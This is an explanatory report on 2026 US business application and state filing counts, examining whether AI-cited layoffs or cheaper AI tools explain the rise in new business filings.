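# New US business filings and AI-related layoffs in 2026

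## The October 2026 claim and the measures behind it

People who start a business in the United States often register a company with a state government and request an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. This nine-digit number identifies the business on its tax forms. The Census Bureau, a federal statistics agency, counts the requests each month and publishes them as "business applications", an early sign of possible new businesses. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find work, counts the layoffs that US employers announce each month and sorts them by the stated reason. During 2026, business applications rose, and AI became the reason employers cited most often for cutting jobs.

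In October 2026, a contributor to the business magazine *Entrepreneur* argued that laid-off workers are using cheap AI tools to start businesses that cost little to launch. The contributor reasoned that new business filings are up and that AI is the most cited reason for the year's layoffs. Both of those claims are based on published counts, but the conclusion is an inference from them and is harder to establish.

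IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Is Now the Top Reason for Layoffs* (2026), published on 17 October, also pairs the two trends, citing 120,136 AI-cited job cuts from January to September and a 15% rise in business applications. The idea had already appeared in February, when *As AI Disrupts the Workforce, These Small Businesses Are Still Safe* (Boitnott, 2026) told *Entrepreneur*'s readers that AI displacement was driving a wave of new ventures and put the increase in ventures after layoffs at 67%. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whose ventures it covers and what the starting point was. In June, *AI-linked layoffs in US spark new wave of one-person start-ups* (Garekar, 2026) tied solo founders to a first quarter in which more than 100 tech companies cut over 115,000 jobs, a figure that counts the industry's job cuts regardless of the reason.

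Others have also argued that starting a business has become cheaper. One entrepreneur quoted in CBS News' *Want to start a business* said "everything has decreased in cost and increased in speed", and Cavanah (2026), in *AI Is Fueling a New Startup Boom*, argued in November that AI makes launching a business cheaper and easier than ever. This part of the argument can be true even if the rest is not, because cheaper tools might raise filings in a year with no AI layoffs.

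The 15% could describe more than one comparison. Business Report's *America's startup boom is real* gives 3.23 million applications for the first half of 2026, 12.1% more than a year earlier. If the quarters are of similar size, a 15% rise over nine months would require a third-quarter rise of about 21%, which is possible. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of 12 November gives 501,609 applications for October, down 6.0% from September, which puts September at about 534,000. That is 20% above the 445,513 for September 2025 in Federal Reserve Economic Data's *Business Applications* (2026), but the 2026 number is seasonally adjusted and the 2025 number is not. The same mismatched comparison for October would show a fall of 7%. The 15% may well be a nine-month figure for all business applications, but the totals do not confirm this, so the 12.1% for the half-year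 is safer to quote.

### From registration to first payroll

A bookkeeper who loses her job could start working for herself the next morning under her own name. The FAQ page of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* explains that a sole proprietor with no employees does not necessarily need an employer identification number and can use a Social Security number for tax instead. If she does nothing more, she appears in no count of filings. This gap is awkward for a claim about cheap one-person businesses, because they can most easily do without the number.

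Suppose she would rather have a limited liability company, which keeps the firm's debts separate from her own. She registers it with her state, and that registration is a state entity filing. Registered Agents Inc., a private firm, compiles these filings nationwide and counted 562,579 in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Entity Filings Set September Record as Missouri Growth Leads* (2026). Founders normally apply for a federal Employer Identification Number (EIN) after the company exists, according to The Business Desk's *The EIN Application Process*, a guide for new owners. When she applies using the IRS's Form SS-4, she enters the Census Bureau's count. September's totals of 562,579 state filings and about 534,000 federal applications are similar, but they record different acts, so a founder who does both appears once in each.

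The Census Bureau's headline series of business applications counts requests for an employer identification number, excluding those for estates, trusts and tax liens and those from certain industries whose applicants rarely go on to hire. The applicant's answers on the form determine whether a request is also counted in the narrower series.

A high-propensity application is one whose details suggest the business will probably have a payroll. It qualifies if the applicant is a corporation, says it is hiring, gives a date for its first wages, or works in an industry on the Bureau's list. The list includes restaurants, hotels and parts of construction, manufacturing, retail, professional services, education and health care. Within professional services, it includes legal work, architecture and engineering, but not accounting, software design or management consulting. The series therefore excludes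 the bookkeeper, who has a one-person limited liability company and no plan to hire, and would also exclude a laid-off programmer who sets up as a freelancer. Planned-wage applications are the high-propensity applications that give a first wage date. Another series counts high-propensity applications from corporations.

The Census Bureau records a business formation when a business that began as an application first owes payroll tax. The formation series cover only employers, so they never count a nonemployer business, such as that of a bookkeeper who works alone, even if she earns a good living from it for ten years.

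The table lists her possible steps alongside the counts. The federal figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026). Each narrower series is a subset of the total.

| What the founder does | Which count records it | Size in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Trades under her own name, with no employees and no number | None of these | Unknown |
| Registers a company with a state | State entity filings | 562,579 (September 2026) |
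| Requests an employer identification number | Business applications | 496,443 (February 2026) |
| Meets any of the Bureau's criteria for likely employers | High-propensity applications | 145,918 (February 2026) |
| Gives a date for first wages | Planned-wage applications | 38,235 (February 2026) |
| Pays first wages within four quarters | Projected business formations | 28,994 (from February 2026 applications) |

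The bottom row is an estimate. Payroll records arrive late, and in early 2026 the Bureau could state actual formations within four quarters only for applications made up to December 2022. For later months it uses a model, which Bayard, Dinlersoz, Dunne and colleagues (2018), in *Early-Stage Business Formation*, set out in detail. The model relates the answers on the form to the chance that an applicant becomes an employer, and so assigns each application *i* a probability *pᵢ* of paying wages within four quarters. The projection for a month with *N* applications is the sum:

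projected formations = *p₁* + *p₂* + … + *p_N*

A large increase in unpromising filings can raise the headline total but barely change the projection. For example, a hundred applications that each have a 1% chance together add one to the projection, while ten that each have a 30% chance add three.

The 28,994 figure is the number of employers the Bureau expects to emerge from February's applicants over the following year, not the number of businesses that opened in February. Because the model projects from past patterns, its projections would be slow to reflect a change in how often founders hire. If AI now does work for which a founder would once have hired a first employee, the projections could be too high until the change appears in payroll records.

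News coverage also uses "formation" to mean a company registration. BenefitsPRO's *Record layoffs spark a surge in new business formations* (2026) reports 45,751 formations in Texas in January, more than the Census Bureau projects for the entire country from a month of applications. The Texas number counts registrations, most of which may never lead to a payroll.

### Filings, people and trading businesses

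An employer identification number belongs to a business, and a person may own several businesses. Someone who opens a cleaning company, a company to hold a rental property and an online shop can make three applications in a year. The definitions for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* give the unit of analysis as a business tied to a number. Writers on the subject often treat a count of businesses as a count of people. *The State of the American Founder 2026* (2026), a report from Tailor Brands, which sells services to new business owners, described March's 580,612 filings as 580,612 "Americans" starting businesses.

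Nobody can correct for this from the published series. Since May 2019 the IRS has required each applicant to name a responsible person with a Social Security number or individual taxpayer number. This stops a company from using its existing employer identification number to obtain more, but one individual can still apply repeatedly. The Census Bureau does not receive that field of the form, so it cannot use it to count the different people responsible for a month's applications.

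Applicants who receive a number also don't have to start trading. Some abandon their plans. Others want the number for a different purpose, and the Bureau's FAQ page mentions protecting against identity theft and helping to establish that someone is an independent contractor. Some applications come from existing businesses, which may need a new number because of a purchase or a change of legal form. The numbers never expire, and the application series doesn't show which plans were abandoned. A low rate of formation doesn't mean that all the other applicants gave up, because these data don't distinguish people who trade alone from people who never made a sale.

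Particular kinds of filer can also move the totals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* methodology page describes a spike in applications from corporations in internet sales. The Bureau found that few such applicants in the past had ever run a payroll, and it removed them from the high-propensity and corporation series in the update published in February 2026. It revised earlier years to match, so a high-propensity figure from a 2025 news story is not comparable with one from 2026. The internet sellers remain in the headline total. In February 2026, retail applications fell by 29.7% from January, or about 32,000. That was slightly more than the total fall across all industries, and it would be hard to attribute to laid-off office workers.

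### How Challenger counts job cuts

When an employer announces how many jobs it plans to cut, Challenger adds the number to its monthly total and files it under a reason. If the employer cites AI, Challenger classes the cuts as AI-cited.

The ranking of reasons for job cuts depends partly on how Challenger groups them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 293,753 of the 1.1 million cuts announced in the first ten months of 2025 came under "DOGE impact", named after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Challenger put another 20,976 under a separate heading for private and nonprofit organizations that had lost federal money. Splitting one cause between two headings, as Challenger did here, or merging two causes under one could change the ranking even if the layoffs stayed the same.

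AI can be the most-cited reason for job cuts without being cited for most of them. Revell (2026), in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*, reported that AI led the list in May for the third month in a row. In March, the first of those months, employers cited AI for 15,341 of 60,620 cuts, about a quarter. Employers also report these reasons themselves, and may prefer to cite AI rather than weak sales. Critics use the term "AI-washing" for blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes.

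The 120,136 figure counts job cuts that employers have announced they plan to make. It does not count displaced workers, the people who actually lost a job because their employer closed, moved, cut the position or lacked work. If a company announces 1,000 job cuts over eighteen months, the count rises by 1,000 that day. But if 300 of the posts are already vacant, 200 people retire or leave on their own, and the company drops 100 of the cuts when orders pick up, only 400 people lose their jobs, some of them more than a year later. The count also misses job losses that are never announced, such as when a small firm quietly lets two people go.

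### Two totals that rise together

Neither count tracks individuals, so comparing them can't establish whether the people laid off are the ones filing applications. Suppose that in one city, 1,000 more people than usual lose their jobs in a year and 1,000 more applications than usual are filed. The totals would be the same if every extra application came from someone who was laid off, or if they all came from employees with side projects and online sellers opening a second company, while the laid-off people found other jobs or were still looking.

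A shared cause could also produce the pattern. If AI tools become cheaper and better, some employers will cut staff and some people who never lost a job will start businesses, so both counts will rise even if no laid-off worker starts one. Laid-off workers may also file months after their employers announce cuts. A worker whose employer announces cuts in September may leave in December, live on severance pay and file to start a business in the spring. The months in which both counts rise are therefore not necessarily the months in which laid-off people file.

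Better evidence would come from following the same people from job loss to filing, or at least from asking new founders what they were doing beforehand. Even a comparison between states casts some doubt on the idea that layoffs drive filings. BenefitsPRO's headline attributes a surge in new businesses to record layoffs, but its article also describes a fall in Florida, where forecasters expected slower hiring and rising unemployment. If layoffs reliably pushed people into starting companies, a weakening job market should have raised Florida's registrations.

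## What the filing counts show from 2004 to late 2026

The Census Bureau's series of business applications begins in July 2004, and for most of the years since, the monthly count was less than half of what it is now. *New business statistics*, a page on the consumer finance site Finder that uses Census data, puts the average from January 2005 to April 2020 at 232,475 a month. Applications were already above that average by the end of the period. *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) gives 292,344 a month for 2018 and 2019, which is the fairer baseline for measuring the pandemic's effect.

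By contrast, the applications most likely to lead to a payroll fell from a monthly average of about 129,000 in 2006 to 97,000 in 2009, after the financial crisis, and had recovered only to 110,000 by 2019, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *High-Propensity Business Applications*. These figures are only roughly comparable because the Bureau changed its definition in 2021, applied the new one back to 2012, and rescaled the older figures to line up with the new series.

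When the pandemic reached the United States in spring 2020, high-propensity applications dropped to 79,254 in April. By July they had more than doubled to 184,256, and total applications reached 552,214. The total then fell but stayed far above its pre-pandemic level. The Bureau first reported 423,095 applications for February 2021, 418,380 for December 2021 and 426,170 for September 2024, all within 2% of one another. The total varied somewhat between those months, with annual applications rising from 5.08 million in 2022 to 5.48 million in 2023, according to Federal Reserve Economic Data, a database that republishes the Census series.

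OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of this plateau. Federal Reserve Economic Data shows an average of about 422,000 applications a month from April to August 2022. The average for January to September 2026 was about 525,000. Of the increase from the 2018–19 baseline to the 2026 average, 56% therefore came before ChatGPT's release. Using the lower 2005–2020 average as the baseline raises that share to 65%.

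Nearly all of the lasting 44% increase in applications since ChatGPT's release came after January 2025, when they dropped to 385,555. Applications had averaged about 434,000 a month in 2024, only 3% more than in mid-2022. The release of ChatGPT did not by itself set off a boom, but AI may still have contributed to the later increase, since the tools of 2025 were much better than those of 2022.

### The rise since January 2025

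Business applications rose throughout 2025. The monthly average grew 20%, from 424,447 in the first quarter to 510,206 in the fourth, according to Federal Reserve Economic Data. *Application Accepted* (O'Trakoun, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes the same rise in weekly data. The four-week average dipped close to 80,000 at the start of 2025, approached 130,000 in December, and was back near 110,000 by the end of February 2026.

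The table compares the seasonally adjusted count for each month of 2026 with the count for the same month of 2025. The figures come from the Census Bureau, Federal Reserve Economic Data and Duprey. They date from different releases, so they may differ slightly from the latest revised figures. For February and March 2025, the table uses the average of the two months, calculated from the quarterly figure.

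| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 385,555 | 526,882 | +37% |
| February | about 444,000 | 496,443 | +12% |
| March | about 444,000 | 493,792 | +11% |
| April | 451,009 | 506,807 | +12% |
| May | 449,117 | 528,929 | +18% |
| June | 459,675 | 535,690 | +17% |
| July | 472,000 | 575,501 | +22% |
| August | 478,074 | about 532,000 | +11% |
| September | 513,819 | about 533,600 | +4% |
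| October | 498,416 | 501,609 | +1% |

Applications in July 2026 exceeded the July 2020 peak. They then fell, and October's total of 501,609 was 6.0% below September's and barely above October 2025's. Duprey points out that October was still the seventh month in a row above 500,000.

The Bureau counted 537,266 applications in November 2025, which the table omits. July is the only month of 2026 so far with a higher count. AI began its run as the most-cited reason for job cuts in March 2026. Most of the renewed rise in applications had happened by then, so AI's new ranking cannot have started it, though earlier AI-cited job cuts might have contributed.

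High-propensity applications have risen much less. They averaged about 147,000 a month from January to October 2026, compared with 154,000 in 2021. Total applications grew by about 16% between those two periods, so all of the net growth came from applications that the Bureau considers less likely to lead to a payroll.

### Whether the 15% is right

The 15% rise that news stories reported in October is correct. Finder counts 4,724,869 applications from January to September 2026, up 15.49% from 4,091,244 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 total exactly matches the quarterly averages in Federal Reserve Economic Data, which confirms that the comparison uses seasonally adjusted counts of all business applications. Finder's monthly labels are less reliable, with errors such as listing July's 578,926 under September, but its nine-month total for 2026 is within about 0.1% of the sum of the months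 in the table.

What the 15% means is another matter. It compares the average level of one period with the average level of another, and applications were rising steeply during the first. The monthly averages are:

- January to September 2025: about 454,600
- October to December 2025: about 510,200
- January to September 2026: about 525,000

Applications rose 12% in the first step and 3% in the second, so about four-fifths of the year-on-year increase happened before 2026 began. "Up 15% this year" therefore doesn't mean that applications grew by 15% during 2026, and the cause of most of the increase must predate that year.

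### How the calendar affects the count

People file more applications at some times of year than at others. Seasonal adjustment estimates this usual pattern from past years and removes it. The Bureau does this state by state and adds up the results. In simplified form:

adjusted count = raw count ÷ seasonal factor

A seasonal factor above 1 means that the month is normally busy. The raw count of applications rose 21%, from 445,513 in September 2025 to 538,984 in October. The implied factors were about 0.87 for September and 1.08 for October, and after seasonal adjustment, applications fell by 2.4%.

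Much of that swing comes from the way weeks fall into months. In their presentation *New Kid on the Block*, Census statisticians Nguyen and Wrona (2019) explain that the tax authority uses a year of 52 or 53 weeks, whose quarters do not always line up with the calendar. They add that the quiet week between Christmas and New Year sometimes falls in the fourth quarter, sometimes in the first, and sometimes in both.

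The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Applications with Planned Wages*, an unadjusted series, shows how large the effect can be. Planned-wage applications rose from 31,323 in September 2025 to 38,902 in October, but fell from 37,911 to 28,444 between the same months in 2026. High-count months in these two years generally have five Wednesdays, which suggests that the Bureau assigns whole weeks to months. October had the extra week in 2025, and September had it in 2026. Year over year, the September count rose 21% and the October count fell 27%.

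This also explains why Business Report's 12.1% rise for the first half of 2026 seemed to require a surge in the third quarter, even though the adjusted months show growth slowing from about 17% in the first half to 12% in the third quarter. Business Report's total of 3.23 million is almost certainly a raw count, because it is larger than the adjusted total of 3.09 million. If the Wednesday pattern holds, the first half of 2026 had 25 filing weeks and the first half of 2025 had 26, so the 12.1% raw rise becomes 16.6% per week, close to the adjusted figure. Over nine months, both years have 39 weeks, so the nine-month 15% is a better number to quote than the half-year 12.1%, which understates the growth.

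Weekly comparisons are even worse. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Applications for the United States*, applications were up 36.7% from a year earlier in the week ending 8 November 2025 and 2.2% in the week ending 22 November.

Even in adjusted data, a year-on-year change depends as much on the earlier month as on the later one. The increase for January 2026 is the biggest in the table mainly because applications were low in January 2025. The increases for September and October are small partly because applications were already high by the autumn of 2025.

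### The state filings

Registered Agents Inc. compiles state entity filings and also sells company formation services, so it has a commercial interest in news of a boom, although the filings themselves are public records. Allwork.Space's *Nearly 3 Million New Businesses Launched In 5 Months* (2026) reprints a company press release that gives 588,673 filings for January 2026, 534,432 for February, 631,373 for March, 595,992 for April and 565,500 for May, or about 2.9 million in total. Pacific Coast Business Times' *Vital signs* (2026) gives 553,918 for July and about 4.12 million for the first seven months. That leaves roughly 650,000 for June, more than the supposed record in March, unless the company had revised earlier months upward.

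By September, state filings for the year had reached 5.31 million, up 16% on the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes. This separate count supports the Census series, which shows a 15% rise. The two agree less well from month to month. State filings were higher in March than in July, while business applications hit their low for the year in March and their peak in July. The state figures appear to be unadjusted, so part of the difference may be seasonal.

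State registrations do not record why founders file them, so the press release's data do not support its claim that the increase is a "direct response to uncertainty".

Some of the growth appears to be local. In September, filings rose by 83% in Missouri, 82.5% in Utah and 77.8% in Maryland, but fell by 5.2% in Florida, the state with the most filings. Those first three states have about 5% of the US population but accounted for about 24% of the national increase over September 2025. Registered Agents noted that Missouri's rise coincided with a change in the state's capital gains tax that may benefit owners who sell a business, but it did not show that the change caused the rise. Cheaper AI tools and national layoffs don't readily explain why filings nearly doubled in only a few states.

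### Why totals for 2025 differ

Published totals for new US business filings in 2025 include 5.6, 5.7 and 5.9 million. The 5.6 million total is the sum of the Census Bureau's seasonally adjusted monthly counts, which came to 5,621,861 in Federal Reserve Economic Data as of January 2026.

Both the raw counts and the revised data give about 5.7 million filings for 2025. In the raw counts, Business Report's growth rate implies about 2.88 million for the first half of the year, July would add about 550,000 at the usual pace of about 110,000 a week for five weeks, and August to December add 2.27 million. In the revised data, Duprey's average of 495,666 a month from January 2025 to October 2026 implies an adjusted 2025 total of about 5.67 million, slightly higher than the January version.

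Revisions of that size are normal. With each release, the U.S. Census Bureau revises the two previous months, along with the current and previous months of the year before. It also recalculates the seasonal factors once a year. *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) put June at 531,423, and the Bureau raised that figure to 535,690 a month later. It lowered July's figure from 578,926 to 575,501, and both changes were under 1%.

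The gap between 5.6 and 5.9 million is more than 5%, which is too large to come from revisions of this kind. The 5.9 million is probably a count of state entity filings. The Registered Agents figures work out to about 4.58 million of these for January to September 2025, and a slower final quarter of around 440,000 a month would bring the year to 5.9 million. If the 5.9 million does count state filings, comparing it with a Census total for 2026 would mix two different measures and understate the growth.

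Mistakes add to the confusion. Finder puts the number of filings in 2024 at 5.48 million in one place and 5.2 million in another, but 5.48 million is the total for 2023.

### Shell companies, fraud and out-of-state filings

The Census Bureau tries to remove the most obvious applications that have no real business behind them. Nguyen and Wrona describe a filter that excludes concentrated spikes, meaning applications that arrive in the same weekly cycle from the same zip code with the same industry code, because they "do not represent an intent to form a business". The filter should catch someone who requests numbers for hundreds of shell companies from one office in one week, but it would probably miss the same person if they spread the requests over several months and industries. Nguyen and Wrona don't say how many applications the filter removes, so the amount of fraud left in the totals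 is unknown.

The U.S. Census Bureau says it cannot draw conclusions about how the IRS's May 2019 rule change affected its counts. Any immediate effect on high-propensity applications was small. They numbered 111,328 in April 2019, 109,447 in May and 110,808 in June.

The U.S. Census Bureau leaves out applications made from other countries, but it might still count foreign online sellers who give a US address. The recent spike in applications from internet-sales corporations may include some of these sellers.

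Registered Agents' published description includes no comparable filter for state filings, which are also easier to misread on a map. A founder in Ohio can register a company in Wyoming, which is popular with out-of-state owners because it charges low fees and keeps their names off the public register. The company needs a registered agent in Wyoming, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf, and thousands of companies can share one agent's address. A high count for Wyoming is therefore weak evidence of how many people in Wyoming are starting businesses. If the founder also registers the company in Ohio to trade there, the national total might include it twice, depending on whether Registered Agents counts second registrations.

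## Three explanations for the rise in filings

People disagree mainly about whether filings rose because of a change in the jobs founders would otherwise have, the cost of starting a business, or founders' need for extra income.

### The choice a founder faces

A simple model compares a business with its alternative. A person starts the business if:

expected profit + value of independence − start-up cost > expected income from a job or job search

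The value of independence is the income a person would give up to be their own boss. In a survey of solo businesses by the payroll company Gusto, 54% of the founders who responded gave being their own boss as a motive, according to the magazine SUCCESS.

Suppose a marketing analyst who earns $80,000 a year is thinking of working for herself. All the numbers here are invented and cover twelve months. She expects a profit of $55,000 before start-up costs and values independence at $10,000. Setting up costs $15,000 without AI tools and $3,000 with them, so the business is worth $50,000 to her without AI and $62,000 with it.

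Now suppose she loses her job. She expects to search for four months on unemployment benefits of $1,500 a month, and then to earn $6,500 a month for the other eight. Her alternative falls from $80,000 to $58,000, or to $48,000 if she expects a six-month search.

| Her situation | Value of the alternative | Without AI, the business is worth $50,000 | With AI, the business is worth $62,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
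| Employed | $80,000 | Keeps her job | Keeps her job |
| Laid off, four-month search | $58,000 | Looks for work | Starts the business |
| Laid off, six-month search | $48,000 | Starts the business | Starts the business |

AI changes her decision only if she is laid off and expects a short job search. If she is laid off and expects a long search, she starts a business with or without AI. While she has a job, she would not leave even if launching were free, because the business would be worth $65,000 and her salary is $80,000. Forgone wages are usually a much bigger cost than launching, and in this example they are more than five times as large.

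In March 2026, more than a quarter of unemployed Americans had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, up from about 18% three years earlier, according to Traders Union's *U.S. workers turn to startups*. One person it describes, Robin Peppers Daniel, lost a job at Wells Fargo in April 2025 and now spends less time on job applications and more on a web design business and a skincare business.

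If a laid-off worker keeps her severance pay whatever she does next, it doesn't change how starting a business compares with her other options. But it can make starting one possible if she has a good idea and no savings. .TECH's *From Severance to Startup* describes a manager named Kirk, whom Google laid off in January 2023 along with most of his thirty-person team. He and former colleagues used their severance to found a software studio that April. Kirk has said that the money let him survive long enough to try.

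AI has a larger effect if it replaces an employee. Suppose someone else with an $80,000 job has an idea that would bring in $110,000 a year but needs an assistant who costs $45,000. With the same start-up costs and taste for independence, the business is worth $60,000 without AI. If a $200-a-month subscription can do the assistant's work, the business is worth $114,600, and this person has good reason to quit a secure job.

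People who start a side business keep their wages and give up only free time. An evening business that earns $9,000 a year won't recover a $15,000 launch cost in its first year, but if the launch costs $3,000, the owner has $6,000 left. Cheaper tools may therefore matter most for businesses that people start while keeping their jobs.

### Layoffs push people out and AI makes starting affordable

Molly Cavanah, an executive at Registered Agents Inc. who writes for *Entrepreneur*, has argued that a weak job market produces founders. Cavanah (2026), in *When the Job Market Tightens, Startups Surge*, wrote in March that people whom big employers will not hire do not wait for a job: "they go out and create it themselves". Her main evidence was the company's count of more than 5.9 million state filings in 2025, up 8% from 2024. (This confirms that the 5.9 million total counts state filings, not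 federal applications.)

That article doesn't mention AI. In August, *Business Formation Is Booming. What's Driving the Surge?* (Cavanah, 2026) added that AI lets one or two people do work "that previously required teams", and listed "a reduction in traditional employment" among several reasons for the boom. Boitnott had connected these two points more directly in February, describing laid-off professionals who turn their skills into digital services, coaching and virtual assistance.

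Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, is even more optimistic. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he said most people don't enjoy their jobs, and that people displaced by AI can learn to use the tools and start their own "mini business".

Sam Brown's story fits this argument well. His employer decided it needed fewer people, and Brown says AI was the reason. Nine months later he was president of Fathom AI, a three-person company, as Lichtenberg reported in *Meet the AI founders using agents to build instantly profitable 3-person companies* (2026).

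The founder in Westfield's *I Was Laid Off Then Founded a Business With 27 AI Agent* (2026) lost a job in 2024 and opened a traditional marketing agency a few months later to support a family, despite having no background in marketing. The agency now uses 27 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to run marketing strategy. The founder appears to have built them after opening the agency and trying ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. In this case, the layoff was enough to prompt the founder to start the business, and AI later changed how it operates.

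People with other good options may also start a business after a layoff. Fortune (2025) profiled King, a 26-year-old who built AI agents at the consulting firm PwC until it laid him off. King says he then received many job offers from major tech companies, but he opened a marketing agency within two months. Given those offers, he must have expected a high profit or valued independence highly. It is unclear why he had not left PwC earlier, but the layoff may have forced him to decide.

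Reporters look for people who have started a business, so such stories don't show how common these founders are. The reports also mix different kinds of founder. News Times' *When firms go low, employees go solo* (2026), which reprints Garekar's article on layoffs and one-person start-ups, features two founders and describes neither as laid off. One is Xiaoyin Qu, a former Meta employee who sells AI tools to one-person firms. When Meta began cutting a tenth of its staff, Qu drove a truck through its headquarters with a lit screen that read "Fired? Start a company before lunch." Qu says dozens of Meta employees got in touch, which shows some interest but not how many started a business. Malone's newsletter about layoffs and new ventures features Kathleen Borgueta, who lost a job because of government cuts at the US foreign aid agency, not because of AI.

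The state filings offer little support either. Wyoming and Montana stood out in 2025, with growth of 35% and 25%, but neither is a center of the technology industry. In January 2026, employers announced 108,435 job cuts, 118% more than a year earlier, but BenefitsPRO reported 540,296 state filings, level with January 2025. Laid-off workers may file months later, and Registered Agents has since raised its January count, so these figures aren't strong evidence against the argument, but they don't show that record layoffs caused a surge in filings either.

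A study of generative AI's effects on workers and start-ups by Gupta, of the University of North Carolina's business school, raises a more serious problem. Displaced workers spent longer unemployed and moved to lower-paid jobs that were less exposed to AI. New firms created enough jobs to offset the cuts at established ones, but the new jobs were more senior. This suggests that many of the people who gained from new firms were not those who had lost their jobs. In the model's terms, a worse job was still the better option for many displaced workers, or the only one they could afford.

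### AI makes starting cheaper for everyone

If AI makes more business ideas profitable, filings could rise without any layoffs. Nasdaq (2026) made this case in June. It found that applications had accelerated since early 2025, as AI tools improved, and attributed the increase almost entirely to one-person businesses.

In the August podcast *The One-Person Business Boom* (Praissman and Normyle, 2026), Nasdaq economist Michael Normyle describes a "marginal entrepreneur", someone whose idea was not quite worth pursuing because it required one or two employees. If a $200-a-month AI subscription can replace those employees, he says, "the threshold for a profitable business becomes much lower to reach". He dates the change to early 2025 because models that reason before answering and tools that write software on their own appeared around then, and people had had two years to get used to AI.

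Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects the same tools to draw people out of good jobs. He told CBS News that experts in consulting, finance and law can more easily "break out and become entrepreneurs and compete with some of the incumbents". The Hoover Institution podcast *AI-Powered Business Formation* (2026) presents research by the economist Liya Palagashvili that also links AI to the growth of one-person businesses since 2024.

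Some founders who had not been laid off say AI enabled them to start their businesses. Lihong Wang, the other founder in News Times' article, left a trading firm in 2025 and launched an investing platform with a co-founder and one engineer. "If AI did not exist, my company probably would not exist," Wang said. Wang estimated that development without it would have taken three to five times as long and required two or three more engineers. Cassidy Winkler was working as a flight attendant when she planned a Pilates business with help from ChatGPT. She now has three studios and 65 employees, as Ember reported in *America's Enterprising Spirit Is Booming After Decades-Long Slump* (2026). She might have opened them without a chatbot, though, since a Pilates studio depends more on space and instructors than on software.

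The data fit this explanation better than the layoff one. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that solo applications had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from likely employers were largely flat. Industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services, accounted for nearly half the growth in solo applications. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, also found the strongest growth in the industries most exposed to AI, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026).

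By August, the monthly increase that Normyle reported had grown from about 60,000 applications to 90,000. Part of the increase is a rebound from a weak start to 2025, when total applications were roughly 10,000 a month below the 2024 average. The rise would be somewhat smaller compared with 2024.

Nasdaq's count of "one-person businesses" is also approximate. The Census Bureau doesn't count solo founders, so Nasdaq counts every application outside the high-propensity series. A lawyer who plans to practice alone is missing from that group, because legal work is on the Bureau's list of industries likely to hire. The group includes people who will later hire staff and people who will never do any business. "Nearly half" of the growth is hard to interpret without knowing what share of applications usually comes from those industries.

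Some accounts of falling startup costs cover too long a period to explain a rise that began in 2025. In Korea Daily's *AI Lowers Barriers to Entrepreneurship*, Angela Lee, who teaches entrepreneurship at Columbia Business School, recalls paying more than $20,000 for a website in the 1990s and says free AI tools can now make one in minutes. But Cavanah's list of what makes starting a business cheaper includes cloud computing, online shop platforms and no-code software tools, all of which were common before ChatGPT. The relevant saving is how much less it costs to start a business with today's AI than with those earlier tools, which is smaller than the saving since the 1990s.

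AI can also raise costs or reduce profits. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese-language report of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes Ben Broca, who runs a company with 10,000 paying customers and no other staff. Broca lost money on many of them because of Anthropic's fees for its Claude models, and switched to free Chinese models. Troy Johnston, who earns about $3,000 a month from an app he wrote with AI, worries that others can copy it just as easily. If start-up costs fall for everyone, competition may reduce each founder's gains.

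Normyle is cautious about the other half of the October argument. He sees no clear effect of AI on the labor market yet, and says job openings for software engineers on Indeed rose 20% in a year. He allows that a soft job market may be pushing discouraged job seekers to start businesses, so layoffs could be contributing to the rise in filings, but his explanation doesn't depend on them.

### A shift that began in the pandemic, and side income

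Most of the increase over the 2018–19 average came before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot explain that part. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says many people who lost jobs in the 2020 shutdowns turned hobbies into home-based businesses. Online selling rose sharply and consulting grew, and in 2023 retail and professional services still led applications. The 2020 layoffs also show that job losses can push people to start businesses even when AI isn't the cause, though those layoffs came with closed offices and a sudden demand for home delivery.

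On this view, many of today's applicants have jobs but need more money. In May 2026, Cavanah told Fortune that "under-employed" Americans were "building side hustles to bridge the gap between rising costs and limited income". Pringle reported the remark in *Business formations hit all-time high as 'under-employed' Americans turn to side hustles* (2026), alongside April's 3.8% inflation and a record low in consumer confidence. Pringle also cited a 2025 KeyBank survey in which 35% of more than 1,000 Americans said they had a side hustle to help pay the bills.

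Wink (2026) reports in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* that solo filings have more than doubled since 2019, while filings by businesses that plan to pay wages are below their 2019 level. Full-time business owners remain about 6.1% of working Americans. Wink gives the hypothetical example of a home health aide who works for an agency and requests a tax number so that she can take private clients on weekends. She keeps her job and has no plans to hire, but the federal data count her as a new business.

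That steady 6.1% share is the best evidence for side businesses. Normyle's extra 90,000 applications a month would come to about 1.1 million a year. If each produced an additional full-time owner in a workforce of about 160 million, the share would rise by roughly 0.7 percentage points in a year, unless many existing owners quit. So most of the extra applications probably haven't produced full-time owners. The steady share doesn't rule out a role for AI layoffs. Even if each of the 120,136 AI-cited job cuts from January to September had produced a full-time owner, the share would have risen by less than 0.1 points.

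Some of the new filings may come from side businesses that already existed. Axios reports that changes in tax policy pushed people who sell on Etsy and eBay to register formally. Someone who had been selling for years would add to the count of applications without starting a new business, losing a job or using AI.

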